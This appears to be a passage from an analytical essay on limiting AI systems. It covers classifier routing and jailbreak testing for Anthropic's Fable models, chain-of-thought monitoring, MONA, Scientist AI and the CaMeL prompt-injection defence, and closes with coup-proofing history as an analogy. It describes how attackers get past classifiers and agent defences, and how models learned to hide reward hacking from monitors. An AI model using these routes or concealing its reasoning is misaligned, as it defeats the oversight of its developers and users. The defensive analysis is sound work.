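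The European Union's AI Act also sets a compute threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but crossing it only triggers extra duties. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. These duties may well make large models safer, but they don't cap ability. A developer who meets them may still train a model with a thousand times as much compute.

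### One model under two names

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest example of holding back part of a model's ability in a product on general sale. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small, vetted group of organisations that defend important software. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions with the same weights. Claude Fable 5, which had additional classifiers, was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber restrictions, went to the vetted group.

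When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system routes it to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. The classifiers mainly cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). Routing is less frustrating than a refusal because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. It also limits how much help a flagged user can get. In cyber tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

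In one set of tests, Anthropic made Fable block flagged requests instead of routing them. The classifiers kept it from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Real attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. An outside tester tried 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable complied with none of the harmful single-message requests. Anthropic also offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody found one in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks preventing them all is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

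### False alarms and changing rules

At launch, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over very different users. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist would trigger the classifiers constantly, while someone who drafts contracts might never notice them.

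Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin in which the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also limits what minor jailbreaks can unlock, because one that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

The first rule to change covered requests for help with research on building advanced AI. Fable initially gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, but Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers were furious. The company apologised and changed to visible routing. A hidden limit may be harder for an attacker to probe, but honest users cannot tell whether a poor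 answer is the model's best. Anthropic had wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might take fewer precautions. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that the company was still using its top model for its own AI research, so the leading developer would pull further ahead. His complaint reverses the usual objection that limits put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, because a developer can withhold an ability from others and still use it.

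On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It investigated and found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If Anthropic is right, the researchers got into the safety margin but did not reach the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. It restored access to Fable on 1 July.

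Anthropic narrowed the biology rules in August. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag and retrained it on new data produced from them. In the company's tests, biology-related routing to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain a patient's lab results, for example, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous material but announced no miss rate, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the change reduced safety.

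The next version brought a similar change for computer security. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the drop came from a new policy that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still rerouted requests to develop exploits or to test a system by attacking it. The safeguards probably also hurt some ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap.

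Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, keep the same arrangement. In most Claude applications, flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions through verification programmes. The safeguards lower performance very little on some technical work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research.

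Cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The likely reason is that routing only works if the fallback model is weak in the flagged subject, and Opus 5 became good at cyber tasks without special training. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage attacks, not far below Mythos 5.2's 76.3% and well above Opus 4.8's score in July. As ordinary models improve, a developer that relies on routing may have to keep an old one in service, and people whose harmless requests are flagged by mistake get a model further behind the one everyone else uses.

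### The ability still exists

Routing does not change a model's weights, so restoring what the developer withheld requires no further training. In this respect, routing is closer to an architectural restriction than to data filtering. An attacker can try to fool the classifier, pass the vetting or steal the weights.

The classifier has to infer a purpose from text, and harmful and harmless work can look much the same. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Attackers might also split a task into many requests that aren't suspicious individually. To catch this, the company keeps traffic on these models for 30 days by default, but it may find the pattern only after the model has answered some of the requests.

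Vetting means judging the person who makes a request rather than the request itself. Anthropic has extended its programme for cyber defenders to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. At each one, employees might misuse their access, or an intruder might take over an account. A shorter list would reduce these risks but leave more defenders with weaker tools. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best models.

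Theft of the weights would bypass both protections. The classifiers are separate systems, so a thief could run Mythos without them and use all of its abilities. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on routing either, because anyone could run the model without it. If a stolen model's training data had been filtered, however, the thief would still have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

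Routing also offers less protection against a model with bad aims of its own than against a dangerous user. The classifiers check the model's output as well as the user's request, so they might stop it from writing an exploit that nobody asked for. But they cover only a few subjects, and a model that approved fraudulent invoices would not need to mention any of them. A cap would make the model worse at planning such fraud, whereas routing leaves its general ability to plan intact.

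## Restricting how an AI system is built

An architectural restriction could stop an agent from paying fraudulent invoices without making it worse at planning, by removing something else the fraud requires, such as a record of last week's payments, a hidden place to work out the scheme or the power to send money. Researchers have proposed restrictions ranging from crude hardware limits to designs with a mathematical guarantee. All of them make the system somewhat less useful, and all still leave ways for the failure to happen.

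### Human limits on memory and speed

The crudest proposal is to give a machine the limits of a human brain. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, took the idea partly from video games, whose designers make computer opponents miss their first shot to give the player some warning. They applied it to artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, to keep it from becoming so much more capable than people that nobody could control it.

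They started with storage, estimating that the brain holds at most about 10¹⁵ bits because it has about 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells. They would allow a machine far less, because software might store knowledge more compactly than neurons do. They considered more than about 10 gigabytes unsafe, since the machine could then store most of Wikipedia. People keep only about seven items in mind at once, so the machine's working memory would hold just two or three pointers to its long-term memory.

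They would also slow the machine down. It might have to wait a tenth of a second before reacting to a complex image, as people do. Its decisions would follow Hick's law, a finding from psychology:

decision time = a + b × H

Here a and b are constants, and H is the uncertainty among the options, measured in bits. Eight equally likely options give 3 bits and sixteen give 4, so each doubling of the options adds the same delay. Delays like these give people time to step in, which helps with Carlsmith's problem of judges who look too late.

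An invoice agent that works no faster than a clerk loses much of its appeal. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a system this heavily constrained might not achieve general intelligence.

Hardware, like training compute, is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. The storage limit can also rule out models that are weak by current standards, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

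Like other limits on capability, these fail if the machine gets more hardware. Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume that other restrictions stop it from buying computing power online or rewriting its own code. They doubt that it could talk a person into lifting the limits, because they think a human-level mind would not be persuasive enough. But human fraudsters regularly manipulate bank staff, so a human-level mind may be persuasive enough. The owner might also undo the limits without any persuasion, by running a thousand slow copies to get more work done.

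### Forgetting between tasks

A simpler restriction on memory is to start every task without information from earlier ones. This is easy with language models because using a model does not normally change its weights. Its information about the current job is in its context, the text it has received and written so far, and the developer can delete that information by clearing the context.

This restriction prevents the invoice agent from carrying out schemes such as taking a little from each of a hundred payments while keeping track of the total, or learning which payments the managers check. It also means the agent misses duplicate bills and can't learn that a certain supplier always forgets to apply the discount.

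Because that loss is annoying, developers tend to put memory back. The scaffolding might save a summary of each session, give the agent a folder for its notes or let it search old emails. Each of these lets the agent pass messages from one session to the next. The company may also create such a channel by accident, for example by letting the agent type remarks into a supplier's record that it reads in later sessions.

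The yes-or-no ledger of paid invoices is safer as memory than a 200-word remark because each answer gives the agent only one bit, while the remark can contain detailed instructions. But an agent that can ask unlimited questions can still gather a lot of information one bit at a time.

Forgetting also doesn't prevent a scheme that each session can work out for itself. If a panel reviews payments above $10,000, an agent trying to avoid review might split large payments into smaller ones. The next session runs the same model on the same instructions, so it may well do the same without any message from the first.

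### Reasoning in readable text

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A standard language model does a fixed amount of internal processing for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down partial results and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this reliance on written steps gives developers a new but fragile opportunity for safety. If a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing parts of it down, a monitor that reads the text may catch the plan before the model acts.

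OpenAI tested this on reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than watching only actions and outputs. This is encouraging for anyone who has to monitor a system more capable than the available judges.

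The main drawback is that developers must give up designs that reason internally without writing anything down, even if those designs work better. They must also resist penalising a model for writing about cheating. In OpenAI's experiments, a small amount of training with this penalty produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with enough of it, models learned to hide their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* explains.

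Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

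If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Someone who counted only mentions would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The penalized run was a single small one, and even at its end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. A monitor would still have been useful, but it would have missed over three times as many shortcuts as before.

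*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same kind of error at another company. It warns that the effect could carry over to later models, because developers may use one model's reasoning to start training the next.

Readable reasoning can also disappear without any such error. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for good-looking answers can also change the reasoning. Developers may also change the architecture. OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor, Sol, and has more control over what it writes. The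 same article quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", even though such monitoring is the company's main bet. Google DeepMind says in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it is preparing to lose this kind of monitoring and would then probably rely on controlling what its agents can do.

Researchers disagree about whether to restore readability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicitly training for it improved monitoring, both for models that had become hard to monitor and for others. Nobody has yet established whether the gains last through further training or hold up when a model adapts to evade the monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) advises against using its own measures as a training goal, because a model might learn to score well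 without becoming easier to understand. Given Google's experience, that caution seems wise for any measure a developer also uses to detect problems.

### Training that looks one step ahead

Readable reasoning may reveal a long-term scheme that a model has already learned. Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is designed to prevent models from learning such schemes during training.

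It changes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come later:

ordinary target at step t = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA cuts off everything after the current step and adds an overseer's approval, A:

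MONA target at step t = r(t) + A(t)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The model can therefore still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

Suppose the invoice agent writes the rules for checking invoices in the morning, applies them in the afternoon and gets a reward for emptying the queue. Under ordinary training, the model learns to write lax rules because they lead to an empty queue. Under MONA, the reward for writing the rules depends only on the overseer's judgment of them, not on the afternoon's reward, so the model gains nothing by making them lax in ways the overseer dislikes.

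The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In a programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them, and ordinary training led it to make the tests too easy. In a loan task with a biased reward, ordinary training led a model to pass a sensitive fact about the applicant from one step to the next in disguised form. In a grid world, an agent learned to block a camera so that it could keep pushing boxes into a hole for extra reward. MONA prevented these multi-step hacks in all three settings without anyone having to detect them first. But the language-model tasks had only two steps each and the grid world was very simple, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

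An AI trained with MONA will miss good strategies whose value the overseer cannot recognise. It would not discover a brilliant opening move in chess that looked like a blunder to the person grading it. MONA also does not stop hacks within a single step, such as a set of rules that looks strict but has a loophole the overseer misses. The researchers accept this trade-off because they consider single-step hacks easier to deal with.

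Long-term hacking can return if the overseer's approval comes to depend on later results. For example, an overseer who starts grading the morning's rules by how quickly the queue emptied lets the later reward influence the earlier step again. MONA removes one incentive to develop long schemes, but it leaves in place any planning ability the model already has, some of which may come from its pre-training text.

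### Systems that answer but do not act

A more drastic restriction is to build a system that does nothing except answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes one called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which produces theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both include estimates of uncertainty in their output. The design is meant to prevent the system from pursuing goals of its own in the world.

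At the invoice desk, Scientist AI might estimate a 30% chance that an invoice is fraudulent and leave the decision to the clerk. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

The drawback is that somebody else has to do the work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, who writes about AI, argues that this drawback is too great for restricted systems to last. Gwern calls a system that only computes and advises a "tool AI", and one that acts by itself an "agent AI". An agent is faster and more valuable commercially because it does not have to wait for a person to approve every step. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent, because they can learn from the results of their actions and learn how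 to learn. If so, owners will keep turning their tools into agents.

Defenders of tools reply that tools and agents will specialise more than they compete. Training a very large model to predict fixed data is an extremely efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, so the large model can remain a tool that does most of the intellectual work while smaller systems built on it take the actions.

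Both sides have turned out partly right. Today's agents are mostly large predictive models with further training and some scaffolding, which fits the reply's account of where their ability comes from. But companies did connect those models to browsers and bank software, as Gwern predicted. The reply is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if most of the ability is in the tool, anyone who has the tool already has most of what they need to make an agent.

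A tool AI might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. The system could give this answer without wanting power. A company that asked for the cheapest way to pay its invoices could get the same advice, and might follow it.

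### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, lets an AI system act but controls what can influence its actions. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or other material that the system will read. These attacks work because a model receives its user's request and the attacker's words in the same stream of text, and no known method makes it reliably follow only the user's instructions.

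In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, one that acts and one that reads, much as offices separate duties among staff. CaMeL builds on that design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works. For the invoice agent, the steps would be as follows:

1. A manager asks the agent to pay today's invoices that match an open purchase order.
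2. A planning model, which sees the request but none of the invoices, writes a short program for the whole job.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line.
4. When the program needs something from an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return values, such as an order number.
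5. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from a tagged value inherits the tag.
6. Before each payment, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules and either allows the payment or refuses it.

Suppose one of the invoices is a forgery that contains hidden instructions for the agent to email the supplier list to a stranger and pay a new bank account. The email never goes out, because the program has no line that sends email and the quarantined model can't add one. The payment instruction is a more serious threat, because the program does make payments. In Willison's original design, the quarantined model could return the forger's account number and the program would pay it. CaMeL's tags mark that number as coming from an untrusted invoice, so a rule can block the payment.

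Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, write such a rule in formal logic:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible run of the program". The rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text.

The rule would stop an ordinary invoice desk from working, because the amounts and account numbers are printed on the invoices. The company could get round this by taking both from its own records. For each open purchase order, the program would use the quarantined model only to check whether any invoice matches. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement to find invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and returns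 only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most get itself misclassified as an invoice.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally states the core guarantee of the two-model design, which is that an injection cannot add a tool call. Even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, the list of actions in the program stays the same. A detector that looks for suspicious text cannot offer this guarantee. Willison points out that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in computer security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

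The division between the two models stops a large share of attacks even without the rules about tags. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. The 16 tasks and 9 attacks make 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a program written for the task. The other 47 need a further defence, because the program already contains the kind of action the attacker wants.

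The guarantee does not cover whether the quarantined model's output is true. If a forged invoice quotes a real order number, the model may answer that the invoice matches. The company then pays the right supplier the right amount for goods that have not arrived. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attacker cannot add a branch to the program, but can show the agent something misleading that sends it down a harmful branch already there. Tags help less here because the same click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

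Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted document. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, which tracks sources as CaMeL does but lets a program explicitly approve an untrusted value. Attacks succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 runs in which they were attempted. In both, the task was to read a bill from a file and pay it, and the attacker had replaced the bill with another. A rule about sources can't distinguish the two bills, since both come from the same file. This is the central problem for an invoice desk, which therefore still needs purchase orders and judges.

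CaMeL also treats the opening request as trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as one of three gaps. If a manager pastes part of a forged letter into the request, the planning model receives the attacker's words.

The division of work also doesn't help if the planning model itself has bad aims. That model writes the program and can include any action in it, so only the rules limit what it can do. Garby and colleagues proved for their own system that even a fully compromised planner cannot exceed what the rules allow, as long as its program contains none of those explicit approvals. A company worried about its own agent, and not just about forgers, should therefore put most of its effort into the rules.

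### How many tasks CaMeL loses

The rules also reduce the number of ordinary tasks CaMeL completes. When Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with the rules off, it completed 66.7% of them with one underlying model and 70.8% with another. With the rules on, it completed 37.5% with either model. There were only 16 tasks, so the margin of error on each figure is over 20 percentage points, but a drop of nearly half is hard to attribute to chance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger set of tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival design that *SecureClaw* introduces completed 59, though a small share of attacks succeeded against it.

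In the banking tests, the rules seemed to add little protection. Without them, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs (under 1%) succeeded, and with them none did. But the tests used the same nine attacks throughout, while a real forger can study the system and keep trying. Whether the extra protection is worth losing half the tasks depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and how determined the attackers are.

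Some of the loss is avoidable. Garby and colleagues' agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules turned off, because it could approve an untrusted value where the task required it. When they removed that option, it completed noticeably fewer. The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output format, because it must write a program to handle the output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results, but writing them is a modest job that a developer does once.

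The loss in performance is harder to avoid when the surroundings are unpredictable. Foerster and colleagues' planner had to prepare for every pop-up and failed click in advance. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Even then, the best models kept at most 57% of the performance they had when they could look at the screen between steps.

### Parts that reopen a blocked path

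A structural guarantee covers only the path it blocks, and it holds only until someone adds a part that reopens that path. CaMeL shows how easily this can happen, sometimes by accident.

In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the rules off, the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool and used the file's contents to choose which branch to run. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. Two attacks succeeded this way.

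Garby and colleagues found another gap in the software around the interpreter. CaMeL restarts a program after some failures, and the loop that restarts it runs outside the code that tracks tags. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, such as whether an account balance is above a certain amount. One attempt reveals a single yes or no, which may be tolerable, but a loop that can repeat the attempt with different amounts can reveal the whole balance, one bit at a time.

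*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that if error messages include the full contents of refused requests, an attacker who sees them can learn about the private notes behind those requests. The paper also shows that error messages are harmless if they reveal only which tool the system refused. A developer who adds a more detailed error log for convenience could therefore undo part of the protection.

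People can also weaken these restrictions. CaMeL can prompt the user to approve an action that its rules would otherwise block, such as an email to an unknown address. Willison worries that users who face too many requests will start approving everything. The company also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and a tired administrator may loosen one to stop complaints.

CaMeLoT catches some of these problems earlier. Before any tool runs, it maps every state the planner's program could reach and searches the map for a run that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends it back to the planner as an example of what to fix. It can also enforce rules about which step comes first, such as confirming an order before paying for it. The map allows every loop to repeat any number of times, so it includes runs that could never happen and raises some false alarms.

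This check examines only the program, not the software around it. Suppose staff at the invoice desk get tired of unexplained rejections and let the planning model read the quarantined model's comments on each failed invoice. The planner might write a better program next time, but a forger could now use those comments to get text to the planner. The guarantee that an injection cannot add a tool call would be lost, even though the company's payment rules had not changed.

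## Limits on what people know, can do and may decide alone

Staff who loosen an inconvenient rule are an old problem. Rulers, generals and banks have long restricted the people who serve them by keeping armies weak, telling workers only what their jobs require, or splitting a dangerous decision between two people. Some of these limits lasted for decades, and their histories show their drawbacks and how people got around them.

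### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs soldiers to fight off enemies, but soldiers strong enough to do that can also overthrow the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

A few countries, such as Costa Rica, avoid the problem by having no army. Some rulers keep an army but make it weaker than it could be. McMahon and Slantchev question the usual view that a more dangerous enemy worsens the dilemma by requiring a stronger army, which is more likely to revolt. They argue that this view overlooks what happens after a coup, when the general who seized power has to face the same enemy.

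Their model has one ruler and one general. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, keeping his present position is worth b, and defeat is worth nothing. Attempting a coup costs him c. His army's strength, s, is his competence multiplied by the resources the ruler gives him. The ruler's own defences have strength 1 and the outside enemy has strength T. An army of strength s beats an opponent of strength T with probability s ÷ (s + T), so:

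value of staying loyal = b × s/(s + T)

value of a coup = s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

Suppose b = 0.25 and c = 0.3, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their graphs, and the army has strength 4, so that a coup would succeed 80% of the time. Against an enemy of strength 4, the army would win half the time. Loyalty is worth 0.125 to the general and a coup only 0.10, so he stays loyal. Against an enemy of strength 1, the army would win 80% of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34, so he rebels.

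A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can therefore always prevent a coup by limiting the army's strength. In this example the limit is about 4.5 against the stronger enemy and 2.2 against the weaker one. The army may then fight less well than the ruler would like.

The danger arises because generals usually know more than rulers about the enemy. If the ruler expects an enemy of strength 4 and equips the army to match, a general who knows that the enemy's strength is only 1 will revolt. A ruler who guesses too low keeps the army loyal but may lose the war. The ruler can't simply rely on the general's estimate, because an army that wants more resources has a reason to exaggerate the threat.

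Coups are rarer during wars and international crises. The model predicts this because war makes it clear to both ruler and general how serious the enemy is. But war also keeps troops busy far from the capital, which could also explain the pattern. Nobody has directly measured how much rulers and generals disagree about threats, so the pattern is only weak evidence that disagreement causes coups.

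### Armies divided against themselves

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria kept large armies and still avoided coups. Each built a parallel military, a second force with its own heavy weapons that reported to the ruler outside the normal chain of command. The ruler recruited it from groups with special ties to the regime and kept much of it near the capital. It had to be able to hold the centres of government long enough to prevent a quick seizure of power, but not to win a civil war.

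Several security agencies also watched the army and each other. Iraq's leaders learned the value of having more than one agency in 1973, when the head of their only one nearly overthrew the government.

Training regular officers well can also help prevent coups. A skilled officer can work out how many units a plot would need to defeat the parallel force, and each unit that joins makes it more likely that somebody will reveal the plot.

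Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad led the last of them and ruled until he died in 2000. Saddam Hussein kept power in Iraq through two disastrous wars, until a foreign invasion removed him in 2003. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, is less favourable to these methods. It finds that they ended runs of repeated coups and gave rulers more time, but that the risk of a coup remained high even for rulers who had lasted many years.

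Asad came close to losing power himself. When he fell ill in late 1983, the largest force in Damascus was the Defense Companies, which he had created to protect the government and put under his brother Rifaat's command. Asad came to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him. In February 1984 he moved two other loyal forces into position in the capital, along with part of an armoured division. The standoff lasted over a month, until Rifaat backed down in a face-to-face meeting. He later went into exile in Geneva. The division of forces worked in that Rifaat could not take the city without a fight, but the threat came from Asad's own brother and the troops meant to prevent coups.

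An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. Such an army often survives a change of regime, so it has little reason to fight a popular uprising. But weak armies may not fight either. In late 2024 rebels took Damascus from Asad's son Bashar in under two weeks. His army, worn down by years of civil war, put up little resistance.

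### What weakened armies lost in battle

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the Soviet Union had recently sent each of them several hundred new T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its T-62s to brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the offensive. Syria gave its T-62s to Asad's guards and two divisions, all of which it held back. Syria's first assault had the advantages of surprise and a detailed plan, but the troops who made it had to use older equipment. Almost all of Syria's T-62s eventually fought, but in desperate later attacks, and the guards seem to have lost many of theirs in a single attack on the third day. Fear of a coup was probably not Syria's only reason for holding these tanks back, since it also meant to use the reserve to exploit a breakthrough.

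In *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2011) describes four practices that weaken an army. Leaders promote officers for loyalty rather than ability, restrict training, make decisions themselves, and stop units from sharing information. These practices make it harder to organise a plot, but also make it harder for infantry, tanks and artillery to fight together.

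South Vietnam's leaders treated most of their army this way, and it fought badly despite enormous American aid. They treated the 1st Division better, and in the war's major battles it performed about as well as North Vietnamese units. National wealth, culture and form of government can't explain the difference, because the divisions belonged to the same army. The 1st Division may have differed from the others in some other way, but the contrast is still good evidence that the restrictions caused much of the other divisions' poor performance.

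The war that Iraq began with Iran in 1980 was a bloody stalemate for most of its first six years. Facing possible defeat, Saddam expanded his parallel force, the Republican Guard, from one brigade to twenty-eight. He could no longer fill it with men from his home town of Tikrit, so he drafted college students and transferred in many of the army's competent officers. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) finds that Iraqi forces became quite effective after he changed all four practices. But Iraq fought poorly again in 1991 and 2003. By then Saddam had formed yet another force, the Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

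In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) concludes that authoritarian regimes facing serious coup threats tend to squander their military power in this way. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that it makes sense for a ruler to choose incompetent generals. They argue that competence costs the ruler nothing while weapons are expensive, so it should be better to hire able officers and give them fewer weapons. This advice follows easily from a model that multiplies competence by resources, because less of one can always offset more of the other. A real ruler might worry that an able general would find allies and weapons that the ruler had not supplied.

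### Guards with no other loyalties

Asad chose his guards for their ties to him. Many medieval Muslim rulers instead bought boys from abroad who had no relatives, land or faction in the country. Egypt's rulers bought many Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The boys' owner converted them to Islam, trained them for years as cavalry and usually freed them at the end, so they owed their whole position to him. They were known as mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "owned".

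Al-Salih Ayyub trusted his mamluks with good reason, because they had stayed with him before he came to power, when most of his other soldiers deserted. After he became sultan of Egypt in 1240, he bought more mamluks than earlier sultans had and housed a regiment of them, the Bahriyya, on an island in the Nile at Cairo.

They were excellent soldiers. In February 1250, a few months after al-Salih's death, they helped defeat a French crusading army at Mansura, and in April the Egyptians captured its king, Louis IX. But the new sultan, al-Salih's son Turanshah, had arrived from abroad with his own followers and began giving them the best offices. In May, officers of the Bahriyya killed him. Al-Salih's widow reigned for about three months, and then a mamluk commander named Aybak took the throne. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

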